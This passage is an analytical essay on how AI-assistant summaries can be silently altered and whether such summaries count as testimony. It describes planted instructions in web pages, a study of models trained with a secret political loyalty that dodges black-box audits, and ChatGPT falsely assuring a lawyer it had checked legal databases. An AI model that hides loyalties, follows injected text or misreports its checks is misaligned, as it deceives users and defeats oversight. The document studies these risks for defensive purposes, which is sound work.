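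The document lists three methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model reads. Steering vectors adjust the model's internal calculations to push the output in a chosen direction, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. According to the June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), such requests now go to an Opus model, as do requests on the other restricted topics.

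*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* sets out an argument for secrecy before criticising the policy. People trying to defeat a safeguard learn much more from a refusal than from a slightly worse answer. But an honest user who triggers the safeguard by mistake won't know it either, so she can't report the error. The company then loses complaints that would help it correct the classifier, and it could widen the restriction without outsiders noticing. After the policy was reversed, one commenter under the post had a request about the mathematics in a machine-learning paper diverted to the weaker model. The work was good, and the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

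This policy concerned technical help rather than summaries, and Anthropic had disclosed it, though only in a long document that few users would read. Still, a provider had a working system for picking out requests on one subject and changing only those answers. In principle, a provider could use the same system on questions about one town's water. There is no public evidence that any provider has done this to summaries.

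Goldman also mentions an earlier dispute in 2026, in which developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it perform worse.

Users discovered the changes to Grok by reading its prompt in February and seeing absurd replies in May. GPT-4o's tone made its change noticeable, and Anthropic described its own safeguards. None of these cases came to light because a reader compared a summary with its source. A provider that altered one answer about lead, in a normal tone and with an unpublished prompt, would have left none of these clues, so the known cases probably don't show how common quiet changes are.

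### Ranking, exclusion and personalisation

A provider's search team can get the same effect as the February line without adding an instruction to the prompt. Providers have to exclude some pages, and the Pravda network is an obvious candidate, but they could use the same method to exclude the site of a residents' group that publishes its own lead tests. Self-interested ranking has a precedent in ordinary search. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping-comparison service above its rivals', and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. No comparable case seems to have come to light in how an AI intermediary ranks its sources.

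An outsider could look for missing pages by asking several assistants the same question. One missing page is weak evidence because even cosmetic edits to a query change much of the source list. A researcher would need many repeated questions on the same subject and would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a site blocking the company's crawler.

Personalisation lets a provider give different readers different summaries. After an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT more flattering, OpenAI found that the chatbot's stored memories of users sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this was a general effect. If a provider slanted answers only for users who owned property near the harbour, an auditor with a new account would see nothing wrong. There is no documented case of a provider slanting answers this way.

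### Advertising in late 2026

Advertising gives a provider a motive to tilt answers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads began in the United States on February 9 for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. By October 21, the ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At the end of August, OpenAI put annualised revenue from the ads at $1 billion.

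The labelled advertisements appear below the answer, and OpenAI chooses them by the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's past reactions to advertisements. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system finds possible matches by turning the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content. A language model also interprets the chat and suggests candidates. Advertisers can't see the queries, according to Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026).

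OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence answers. It also says in its help pages that they run on separate systems from the chat model, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. Advertisers don't see users' chats, and OpenAI keeps advertisements away from health, politics and other sensitive topics.

If the design works as OpenAI describes it, a water-filter company can't pay to change what the resident reads about lead. But OpenAI has its own commercial interest, and it could train the chat model to give answers that lead people to shop without connecting the model to the advertising system. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) divides commercial influence into four tiers, from mentioning a particular product up to gradually shaping what users want. Current advertising is mostly in the lowest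 tier. Gradual changes in what users want would be much harder to detect, because no single sentence would show the influence and an auditor would have to follow users over time.

The paper recommends comparing a sponsored answer with the answer the same system would have given without the commercial influence. Researchers could approximate this with OpenAI's free accounts, which let users turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. They could ask the same questions many times on accounts with ads on and with ads off. A consistent difference would be hard for OpenAI to explain, but finding none would not rule out a commercial slant that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone.

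The boundary between advertisements and answers is less clear elsewhere. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies advertisements in MCP servers, which are outside services that supply assistants with tools and data. These servers put advertisements into the results that the model reads and uses for its answer. They are already in use, and the company that runs the assistant need not have arranged them. OpenAI has been testing "Sponsored Agents" since September, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors, so in this case the user chooses to talk to an advertiser.

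Labelled advertisements and advertisements in tool results are established practice. Secretly paid recommendations are also possible. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which most models favoured a more expensive, sponsored flight when the operator's instructions nudged them towards it. But there is no public evidence that a major provider has sold such recommendations.

### Pressure from governments

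A provider may also change its answers because a government wants it to. China applies this pressure openly, through regulation. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment.

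Unlike a refusal, an omission that a provider makes to comply with official rules is invisible to the user. DeepSeek's failure on NewsGuard's question about Bucha is consistent with official pressure, but one answer isn't enough to distinguish the effect of the rules from that of the training text.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, that directed US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into these models unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Taken at face value, that rule targets a form of silent manipulation. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, so the government is deciding what counts as neutral in a dispute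 on which it holds a position.

The order covers federal purchases, not the version of ChatGPT that the resident uses. But a company might still prefer to train one model for all its customers, and then a condition in a government contract would affect everyone's answers. It is hard to tell from outside whether this has happened. The Chinese rules and the American order are both public, so readers can at least know which way each government is pushing providers. They would probably not know if an official made a private request to a provider.

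Governments can also affect whether a model is available. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, following a US export-control directive. The suspension affected people's access to the model rather than the content of its answers.

### Hidden loyalties

A model with a hidden loyalty secretly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, its principal, while otherwise behaving normally. It could respond to many situations in which its principal had something to gain, whereas a simple backdoor produces a fixed response to a fixed trigger, such as a code word. In the water example, the model might summarise every utility's test results accurately except those of one company.

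Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They further trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage users to act, even violently, when the users expressed extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on. In similar training conversations without those views, or with a different politician, the model refused.

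The finished models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of conversations that lacked it, and at most 1% of conversations that involved another politician. On ordinary requests, they behaved almost exactly like the original model.

The researchers then tried to find the loyalty with black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. These included asking the model about its loyalties, writing the start of its reply, and having it generate both sides of a conversation. The methods never worked when the auditor didn't know who the model was loyal to, even if they knew what condition activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the detection rate was between 0% and 17%, depending on the method and the model. An automated auditing agent did little better, and without the name it couldn't reliably tell the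 loyal models from the originals.

This is discouraging for outside auditors, who usually have no other kind of access. The experiment was small, with 30 responses for each combination of method, model and level of knowledge, and the largest model was far smaller than those behind popular assistants. It also tested incitement, which is easy to notice. A loyalty that only removed four bad readings from a summary might be harder to recognise, because each answer would look as if it had simply been shortened.

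Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers had another language model rate how concerning sampled conversations were, and it picked out planted examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. Despite this dilution, the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the relevant conversations.

White-box methods, which examine a model's internal calculations, might also detect hidden behaviour. In one blind test, teams with such methods identified a hidden objective. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that success depends heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour in the test model. One training method often made the behaviour harder to find, and most other patterns did not carry over between behaviours, detection methods or model designs. A technique that works on a laboratory example may therefore fail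 on a loyalty that someone has carefully hidden.

Researchers have demonstrated that an assistant can have a hidden loyalty, but nobody has yet publicly documented one in a deployed assistant. With detection rates near zero, the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. The better detection methods also require training data or model internals, which the provider controls. These methods could help an honest company catch a disloyal employee or a contaminated dataset. But if the company's leaders had ordered the loyalty, outsiders investigating them would need their permission to use these methods.

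## Whether an AI summary is testimony, and whose word it is

When the summary on the resident's screen reads "All forty taps tested were under the legal limit", she will probably believe it, much as she would believe a neighbour who worked at the utility and told her the same thing. The neighbour's statement would be testimony, which in philosophy means any act of telling, spoken or written. Philosophers disagree about whether the assistant's summary is testimony too. The answer affects what she needs to know before she can reasonably believe the summary and, if someone altered it, who has wronged her.

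### Why a person's word can justify a belief

David Hume argued in 1748 that people believe reports because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. On this view, a report is evidence in the same way that smoke is evidence of fire. Philosophers call the view reductionism because it reduces trust in speakers to perception, memory and induction. Critics object that nobody has checked enough reports to know that people in general tell the truth. Elizabeth Fricker's version requires only that a hearer have grounds to think that this particular speaker is sincere and knows the subject. The hearer gets some of these grounds by watching for signs of dishonesty or confusion. Even this may be too much to require of small children, who learn a great deal from their parents before they can assess anyone's sincerity.

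Reductionists can treat the summary as evidence even though it has no ordinary speaker, just as they treat smoke as evidence of fire. If the assistant's past answers have matched the facts, the resident has some reason to believe this one. But Fricker's monitoring does little for her, because an altered summary can read as smoothly as an unaltered one, without the hesitation that might give away a lying neighbour. Freiman (2024) reports in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony". Yet she accepts that a passenger who learns that the voice is automated can go on believing it. The passenger presumably knows enough about railways to expect accurate announcements, but the resident knows much less about who can change her assistant's answers.

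Thomas Reid thought that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them. A child who demanded evidence before believing anyone would never learn enough to assess it. C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge defend modern versions of this view, on which a hearer may believe what someone tells her unless she has a reason not to. Burge argued in 1993 that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and that a rational source is normally a guide to the truth. Critics usually object that this default entitlement to believe excuses gullibility.

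An AI summary is intelligible, and rational people wrote most of the text that the model learned from. But someone who plants a page or edits a system prompt can make a falsehood just as intelligible. The reader's entitlement to believe the summary lapses only when she has a reason for doubt. Silent manipulation doesn't give her one, so she is still entitled to believe the altered summary. Either the entitlement is too generous, or this is Hardwig's point that a deceived person can reason well.

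Defenders of default entitlement often reply that hearers filter what they hear without noticing. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, mentions a talk in which the philosopher Adam Carter made this defence for ChatGPT, and gives a simple model of how filtering could work. Let *a* be the probability that the AI's statement is true. Let *b* be the probability that the reader judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that a statement she accepts is true is then

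*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If 60% of a source's statements are true, and a reader correctly judges 90% of both the true and the false ones, about 93% of the statements she accepts will be true. Iizuka is cautious about applying this to AI, because nobody knows whether false AI statements carry the signs that human falsehoods do. Altered summaries are a harder case. If the reader can only guess, she judges 50% of statements correctly, and 60% of those she accepts are true, so her judgment doesn't improve on the source. If a manipulator makes the falsehood sound more plausible than the truth, her accuracy could fall to 30%. Only 39% of the statements she accepts would then be true, compared with 60% if she accepted everything.

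Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman object to treating a speaker's word as mere evidence, like a footprint, which is evidence whether or not anyone meant to leave it. Moran argues that a person who openly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the hearer a reason to believe the speaker. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. These views, known as assurance views, explain why someone who believed a lie has a complaint against the liar. Jennifer Lackey and others object that an assurance from a hopelessly unreliable person seems to give no reason to believe anything, so reliability may matter more than the assurance.

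On an assurance view, a summary is testimony only if someone takes responsibility for it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion from Robert Brandom's philosophy of language, in which asserting something means committing oneself to defending it and acting on it. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire without understanding that this is a reason to leave hasn't really asserted it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't make such commitments because they can't bear responsibility, so their output justifies belief only if a person vouches for it.

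Sparrow and Flenady compare AI output to a trained parrot that squawks "That is red!" at red things. Brandom accepts that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, if the two reliably go together. This somewhat weakens Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion, because a reader could likewise draw inferences from a reliable summary without asking who vouches for it.

It is doubtful whether any provider has vouched for the resident's answer. Google and OpenAI both warn users about mistakes, but put summaries where people will rely on them. An assurance theorist could hold that a clear disclaimer cancels the invitation to trust, but this seems unfair to readers who never see it. If the resident repeats the answer to her neighbours, she vouches for it herself. On Sparrow and Flenady's view, she could then offer "the machine said so" as an excuse but not as a justification.

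*AI assertion* also requires that the people who deal with a speaker be able to sanction it. A provider can retrain a model that gives bad answers, but the resident can do little more than complain.

### Instrument, testifier or something else

If the summary isn't testimony, it might be more like an instrument reading. Someone who believes a thermometer's reading needs the device to be reliable, and needs some reason to think it is. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, treat beliefs gained from chatbots as beliefs of this kind. They compare chatbots to "surrogate experts", tools that can't testify but can pass on what real experts have said. They also note that an expert who understands how a thermometer works can confirm that it is in order, but no expert can do this for all of a chatbot's answers.

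Freiman objects that accounts of instruments deal with signs, such as a needle on a dial, not language. A needle can point to the wrong number, but it can't leave out four taps or attribute a claim to the wrong laboratory. Freiman also thinks that ordinary testimony is the wrong category, because the standard theories assume a testifier who has intentions, answers to norms and can be an object of trust. In 2023 he proposed a category between the two, technology-based belief. The source of such a belief is non-human, like a thermometer, but produces sentences, like a speaker. Iizuka objects that this is only a rough sketch, because Freiman doesn't explain when such a belief is justified.

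Freiman's later paper is more definite. It counts an output as "AI-testimony" if it meets three conditions:

- It states a proposition, or the reader can infer one from it.
- An AI system generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
- The reader experiences it much as she would experience a human's testimony.

For her to gain knowledge from it, the proposition must also be true.

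The condition about human involvement excludes a recorded announcement from AI-testimony, because a person composed it. It also excludes a text message from Freiman's brother that his phone reads aloud, because his brother thought of the words and sent them. A virtual assistant can give AI-testimony when it looks up the number of vaccine doses given so far and builds a sentence around the figure, because nobody thought of that sentence or decided to send it.

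Silent manipulation makes this condition hard to apply. Suppose the utility hides the sentence "All forty taps tested were under the legal limit" in its results page, and the assistant repeats it. Somebody at the utility wrote those words and meant them to reach readers, so the case looks more like the brother's message than the vaccine figure. This summary would be a disguised human message, whereas an honest one would be AI-testimony, but the resident would see no difference between them. Although Freiman's distinction is sensible, it can't help her decide what to believe.

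In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that defining AI-testimony does little to settle when anyone should rely on it, and that Freiman's definition leaves out cases it should include. In Bell's example, a student has several language models write essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and submits one of them. Her professor realises that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because a human selected the text, it may not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's definition.

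Bell recommends reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, unless the differences between them affect the question. He includes the possibility of hacking among these differences, but thinks none of them matters much when a layperson has to choose between two AI systems. That seems wrong if either system might have been tampered with, since a hacked system may be wrong on exactly the question she asks.

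Some philosophers call AI output testimony. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends the idea and argues that Freiman's notion of "quasi-testimony", a forerunner of AI-testimony, is unnecessary. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat the output as testimony, since they trust it more on some subjects than on others and adjust for its past performance. But people also adjust their trust in a cheap bathroom scale this way, so the habit doesn't show that AI output is testimony.

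Iizuka discusses Billy Wheeler's argument that a machine counts as a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. Iizuka doubted that ChatGPT could do this. The test models that Lamerton and Roger trained to serve one politician came closer. Tampering with a model that was only an instrument might therefore make it a testifier by Wheeler's criterion.

Iizuka proposes classifying beliefs by how the reader takes the output, whatever the source is. A reader who takes it at face value regards the source as a testifier, while one who uses it as a clue to something else regards the source as an instrument, even if it is a person. In a famous anecdote, a shoeshine boy told the investor Joseph Kennedy that stocks were a good way to get rich, and Kennedy decided to sell his own. The boy's words led Kennedy to form a belief, but not the one the boy expressed.

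A source that someone uses as an instrument doesn't have to be accurate. Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late, and can still tell the time from it if the clock stays ten minutes fast, he has good reason to think it does, and he subtracts correctly. ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese as ordinary losing, so a user who knew this could correct the translation. Users of a popular chatbot can share what they learn about its quirks.

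This describes careful users well and avoids the dispute over whether a model has intentions. But a clock that somebody secretly resets isn't stable, and an owner who keeps subtracting ten minutes will be late. Users can learn about ChatGPT's trouble with "defeat" because many of them run into it, but they would probably never notice a change to one answer about one town's water.

Iizuka's proposal also leaves open who is answerable for the summary. The resident might believe it while her neighbour treats it as evidence of what the utility wants people to think. The summary would then come from a testifier for her and an instrument for him, even though whoever altered it did the same thing to both of them.

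### Whether the summary passes on the source's word

Someone who hears a messenger read out a letter believes the letter's author. If the assistant works like a messenger, the resident has the laboratory's testimony, and it hardly matters whether machines can testify.

Some summaries come close to this. "Four of forty taps exceeded 10 micrograms per litre, and the worst reached 22" comes straight from the table, and the laboratory's staff would stand by it. But suppose the report only lists the readings, and the summary reads "The water did not meet the legal limit." That is true, but the laboratory's staff never said it, because the model combined the readings with a rule from another page. If the model also drew on news coverage and the utility's publicity, the result might not be any one author's word.

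*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of people's testimony without becoming a testifier. It predicts that training preserves general patterns in what people say better than it preserves their exact words, their identity or the reasons for doubting them. Retrieval can restore some of this by letting the assistant quote and link to the report. But the assistant can still leave out the four bad taps, which are the resident's reason for doubting that a low average means safe water.

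Whether the resident can learn from a summary that goes beyond its sources depends partly on an older dispute over whether speakers can pass on knowledge they don't have. On the transmission view, they can't. If current models have no beliefs, as most philosophers assume, then on this view they have no knowledge to pass on. A defender could still say that the resident learns about the four taps from the chemist, through the model. But if nobody had yet concluded that the water failed, nobody had that knowledge to pass on.

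Lackey rejects the transmission view and holds that testimony can generate knowledge that the speaker lacks. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of her 2008 book, introduces her best-known example, a devoutly Christian schoolteacher called Stella. Stella teaches evolution accurately and from good sources, but doesn't believe it. She therefore doesn't know it, but her pupils can come to know it from her. Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's words, not beliefs.

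Defenders of transmission reply that somebody earlier in the chain, such as a biologist, did know. This reply works for Stella and for the four taps, but not for the conclusion that the water failed, if the model was the first to produce it. Lackey's view fits that case better, though imperfectly. Her definition of testimony covers communications that a hearer reasonably takes to convey information, but Freiman points out that she also holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons.

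On Lackey's view, hearers can learn from reliable words, but silent manipulation makes words unreliable. In *Learning from Words*, another review of the book, Zimmerman (2008) accepts that hearers can learn from someone who doesn't believe what she is saying, provided that her testimony is reliable, safe and sensitive. Roughly, testimony is safe if it couldn't easily have been false, and sensitive if the speaker wouldn't have given it if it had been false.

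Suppose the utility has planted its hidden sentence but the model happens to ignore it, and the summary correctly reports four failures. The resident has a true belief from a faithful summary. If the model might easily have followed the instruction, though, the summary wasn't safe, and she may not know that the taps failed. Attempted tampering can therefore deprive a reader of knowledge even when it doesn't change the summary.

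### Whether an intermediary can betray its reader

Many philosophers follow Annette Baier in distinguishing trust from reliance. A person relies on a shelf but trusts a friend, and only the friend can betray her. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people can also have a kind of trust in objects. To trust a source on a subject, in this sense, is to be disposed to accept its answers at once and to deflect questions about whether to accept them. A novice climber may know that modern ropes almost never break and still worry halfway up the wall. She relies on the rope but doesn't yet trust it, whereas an experienced climber doesn't think about whether it will hold.

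Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because they can't question everything. They treat trusted sources much as they treat their own memories, acting on the information without checking it again. A shorter account in the New Statesman (2021) describes trust as opening "pipelines into your mind" that are both efficient and dangerous.

The attitude can survive general doubts. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how fallible memory is but never questions her own memory of breakfast. Similarly, a reader may sincerely agree that AI systems make mistakes and still accept every summary she gets, so a general warning may not protect her much.

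Nguyen thinks betrayal can happen without a broken promise. People feel betrayed by a failing memory because it was part of how they thought and acted. A collapsing shelf is annoying, but a driver reacts more sharply when her car's steering suddenly fails because she had come to use the car almost as a part of herself. If the resident consults her assistant all day and acts on what she reads, it makes sense for her to feel betrayed when she discovers the missing taps, while someone who had tried the assistant once would probably just be annoyed.

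Sanford Goldberg argues instead that a person who feels betrayed by a phone is really blaming the company that made it. Nguyen replies that makers often can't understand or control what they have built, and that a climber who wonders about an old rope isn't wondering about the manufacturer's intentions. This reply is convincing when an outsider has planted a falsehood without the provider's knowledge, but much less so when the provider ordered the change, because then the provider's intentions are the problem. The resident would feel the same in both cases, so she can't tell from the feeling whom to blame.

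### Who told the resident something false

Suppose again that the utility hid the sentence about all forty taps in its results page, and the assistant repeated it. Neither the provider nor the laboratory knew. The accounts disagree about who, if anyone, has told the resident something false.

| Account | Who told her something false | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Possibly nobody | The summary is misleading evidence, whether or not anyone counts as its speaker |
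| Default entitlement | The utility, on Burge's version | It is the rational source behind the words |
| Assurance | Nobody, unless the provider vouched for the answer | The utility hid its part, so it never openly gave her its word |
| Instrument-based belief | Nobody | A thermometer gives a false reading if someone holds a match to it, but nobody has told anyone anything |
| Freiman's AI-testimony | The utility | It composed the sentence, and the assistant relayed it |
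| Iizuka | The assistant, if she took the answer at face value | She regarded it as a testifier |
| Lackey | The utility | It is a person or group that meant the words to inform her |

On an assurance view, the utility has not told her a falsehood, because it hid what it was doing. That seems odd, but Moran and Hinchman can still accuse it of deceiving her, the way someone deceives by planting false footprints. The laboratory has told her nothing false on any of these accounts, but she may well blame it if the summary cites its report.

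The answers change if an employee of the provider adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to describe this utility's water favourably, and the model composes the false sentence itself. Nobody wrote that sentence, so on Freiman's account it is probably no longer a relayed human message. Freiman would assign responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system, but admits that this is hard when many people are involved. The employee wrote the instruction, colleagues may have failed to review it, and the company offered the summary to the public. If offering it counts as vouching for it, an assurance theorist can hold the company responsible, much as a newspaper must answer for a false story that one reporter slipped in.

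The resident can't find out which of these things happened by asking the assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces chatbots' standard denials of consciousness to a small, carefully chosen set of training dialogues. A chatbot's assurance that nobody has altered its answer could likewise come from its training rather than from any check.

Fault is harder to assign when the summary correctly gives the average of 4 and the limit of 10 but omits the four bad taps, because nobody has told the resident anything false. An assurance theorist could argue that anyone who invites her to rely on an answer also takes some responsibility for what it leaves out. Whether the provider has taken on that responsibility depends on what it has led her to expect.

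## Which ordinary reasons for trust survive hidden tampering

Whoever is to blame for a false summary, the resident still has to decide whether to believe the one on her screen. People have familiar ways of deciding whether to believe strangers' claims. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2025) examined five of them and concluded that each at least partly fails for chatbots. He asked whether a chatbot could earn even the modest trust he gives an online shop when it lists an item as out of stock and he believes it without checking further.

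Magnus submitted his paper in November 2023 and revised it in May 2024, and his main example comes from ChatGPT 3.5, an older system that did not search the web. His objections therefore need to be tested against assistants that search and cite. Tampering should be considered separately, because a method that catches honest mistakes may miss deliberate changes.

### Five ways of judging a source

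People often believe a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be one, because it can't care whether what it produces is true. He calls its output bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning speech produced with indifference to the truth. A model trained on everything people have written about chess might play a decent game, but it might also make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer, because it only models what people say. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers who had cited fake court cases that ChatGPT had generated. ChatGPT's replies to one of them included an assurance that it had checked the legal databases, which it had no way of doing.

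But the online shop's website doesn't care about truth either, and Magnus presumably believes it because the page is connected to a record of the stock. Retrieval gives an assistant a similar connection, and Magnus himself wrote that real citation involves consulting sources, which assistants now do. When a summary links to the laboratory's report, the reader relies on the laboratory's authority, and the assistant only has to pass on the findings accurately. Tampering can corrupt that step. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant write "All forty taps were under the limit" above a link to the report, the resident still has excellent reasons to trust the laboratory, but none of them support the sentence. Citations have made invented sources less of a problem, but they also let a manipulator attach a false claim to a real authority.

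The second method is to judge by style. Harry Collins and Robert Evans call fluency in the language of a field "interactional expertise." People who can talk like physicists have usually learned some physics, so a reader can treat their fluency as a sign of knowledge. A language model is fluent whether or not the content is right, even when it can search. Tampering makes style only slightly less reliable as a guide. A crude press release might have put the resident off if she had read it herself, but the assistant restates its claims in the same even tone as everything else.

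Readers can also ask whether the content is plausible. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" took its name from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can see that this is wrong without knowing what the thesis is. Magnus accepts that readers can reject absurd answers this way, but he denies that they can accept an answer because it sounds plausible, since a chatbot gives no sign of whether it is asserting something or guessing. His claim about chatbots is less true now, since assistants sometimes express doubt, as Meta AI belatedly did in NPR's test.

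A plausibility check would have caught Grok's remarks about South Africa, but a sensible manipulator chooses a falsehood the reader already expects. If the resident assumes tap water in her country is generally safe, the false summary will sound more plausible to her than the true one, and the check could lead her to doubt an accurate answer.

Calibration means testing a source on what one already knows and then trusting it on the rest. This works for ordinary sources because a source's reliability would only by coincidence end exactly where the reader's knowledge does. With ChatGPT 3.5, it often did end there. When first asked about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of papers use, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. But if it was asked first about the related and much-discussed argument from inductive risk, it could give a pretty good answer and then write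 several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. A reader who had calibrated on the first answer would have believed the second. An assistant that can look up the handful of papers should make this mistake less often.

Calibration is almost useless against tampering, though. A manipulator wants the source to be wrong on exactly the questions the reader can't check, because altering an answer she could check would waste effort and might expose the tampering. If the source answered every question about the mayor and the council elections correctly, the resident would still learn almost nothing about whether to trust its answer on lead.

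The last method is sampling, which means believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. He also wonders why a reader who consults traditional sources as well would need the chatbot. One answer is that a summary can point her to the right page of a long report, which she can then read herself.

Sampling holds up better than the other four methods, but how well depends on where the tampering happened. The line in Grok's prompt about Musk and Trump affected only Grok, so a user who asked Gemini the same question might have noticed the missing sources. A planted memory affects one account, so asking from another person's account avoids it. But twenty planted articles in a data void can affect every assistant that searches the web, so several matching answers may all come from the same planted articles.

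### Choosing between two assistants

Suppose ChatGPT tells the resident that the water passed and Gemini tells her that it failed. Her position resembles that of a juror listening to two opposed expert witnesses. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use in such a case:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
- agreement from other experts;
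- appraisals by people who rate experts, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past track records.

Goldman's best-known point is that a guru's thousand slavish followers add nothing to the guru's own word, because they believe whatever the guru believes. Goldman uses probability theory to show that this can also be true of followers who aren't slavish. Someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time still adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. A second person's agreement counts only if that person had some chance of avoiding the first person's error. Two eyewitnesses who saw the same event separately meet this condition, and so does a scientist who checks a colleague's reasons for flaws before agreeing.

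Three assistants that retrieve the same press release are followers in Goldman's sense. Citations can reveal this, since a resident who sees the same newsletter cited under all three answers knows that she has one source. Different links are weaker evidence of separate sources, because one firm may have written all the pages.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is open to at least some doubt, because a follower who chose a guru carefully gives some evidence that the guru is worth following. Assistants also choose which pages to use, so if three assistants with different ranking systems choose the same page, their agreement may count in its favour. But businesses now write pages so that assistants will choose them, and for those pages agreement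 is mainly evidence that the businesses succeeded.

A novice can use experts' arguments directly, by seeing for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. She can also use them indirectly, by noticing that one expert rebuts every objection while the other can't, and inferring that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because coached witnesses give them too. Language models reply smoothly on almost any subject, so the indirect method is nearly useless for comparing assistants.

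The resident has a better chance of settling the dispute directly than Goldman's novices did. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes settling the disputed issue for oneself as extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. That is true of the chemistry, but comparing forty numbers with a limit of 10 takes no training. The resident can ask each assistant to quote every reading over the limit, then look for those rows in the table.

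Ratings are less useful. The audits by NPR and NewsGuard can show which assistants handle known falsehoods well, but not whether someone has interfered with an answer about one town's water.

Evidence about interests survives better, because a reader can have it without access to the system. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A user can be more careful with Grok's answers about Musk without seeing its prompt. But the provider is only one of the parties who could interfere, and the reader may never have heard of the others. She can still ask who would gain from the answer. If the utility is facing a lawsuit over lead, a reassuring answer about its water deserves more suspicion than the same answer about the next town's.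 From this she can judge where tampering is more likely, but not whether it happened.

According to Goldman, track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can check them because some claims that only experts can assess at first become easy for anyone to check later. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, ordinary people can't assess the prediction today, but anyone there on that day will be able to. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably has real expertise.

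AI intermediaries fit this model badly. Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" because the company may adjust one between two visits. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious bad answer, it may have improved generally, or the company may have fixed only that answer. The track record a reader has seen may therefore belong to a system that no longer exists. Omissions are also rarely as visible as an eclipse. The resident would find out about the four missing taps only if something else led her to them, so her assistant's record might look perfect to her even if it had often left out important facts.

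### What a reader can infer from silence

Much of what people believe rests on not having heard otherwise. Sanford Goldberg discussed this reasoning in the book chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Palermos gives everyday examples in *Spreading the Credit* (2015). A man knows there is no protest in the city centre because his radio has been on for twenty minutes and nobody has mentioned one. He knows Madonna was still alive this morning because his daughter follows her avidly on Twitter and looked fine at breakfast.

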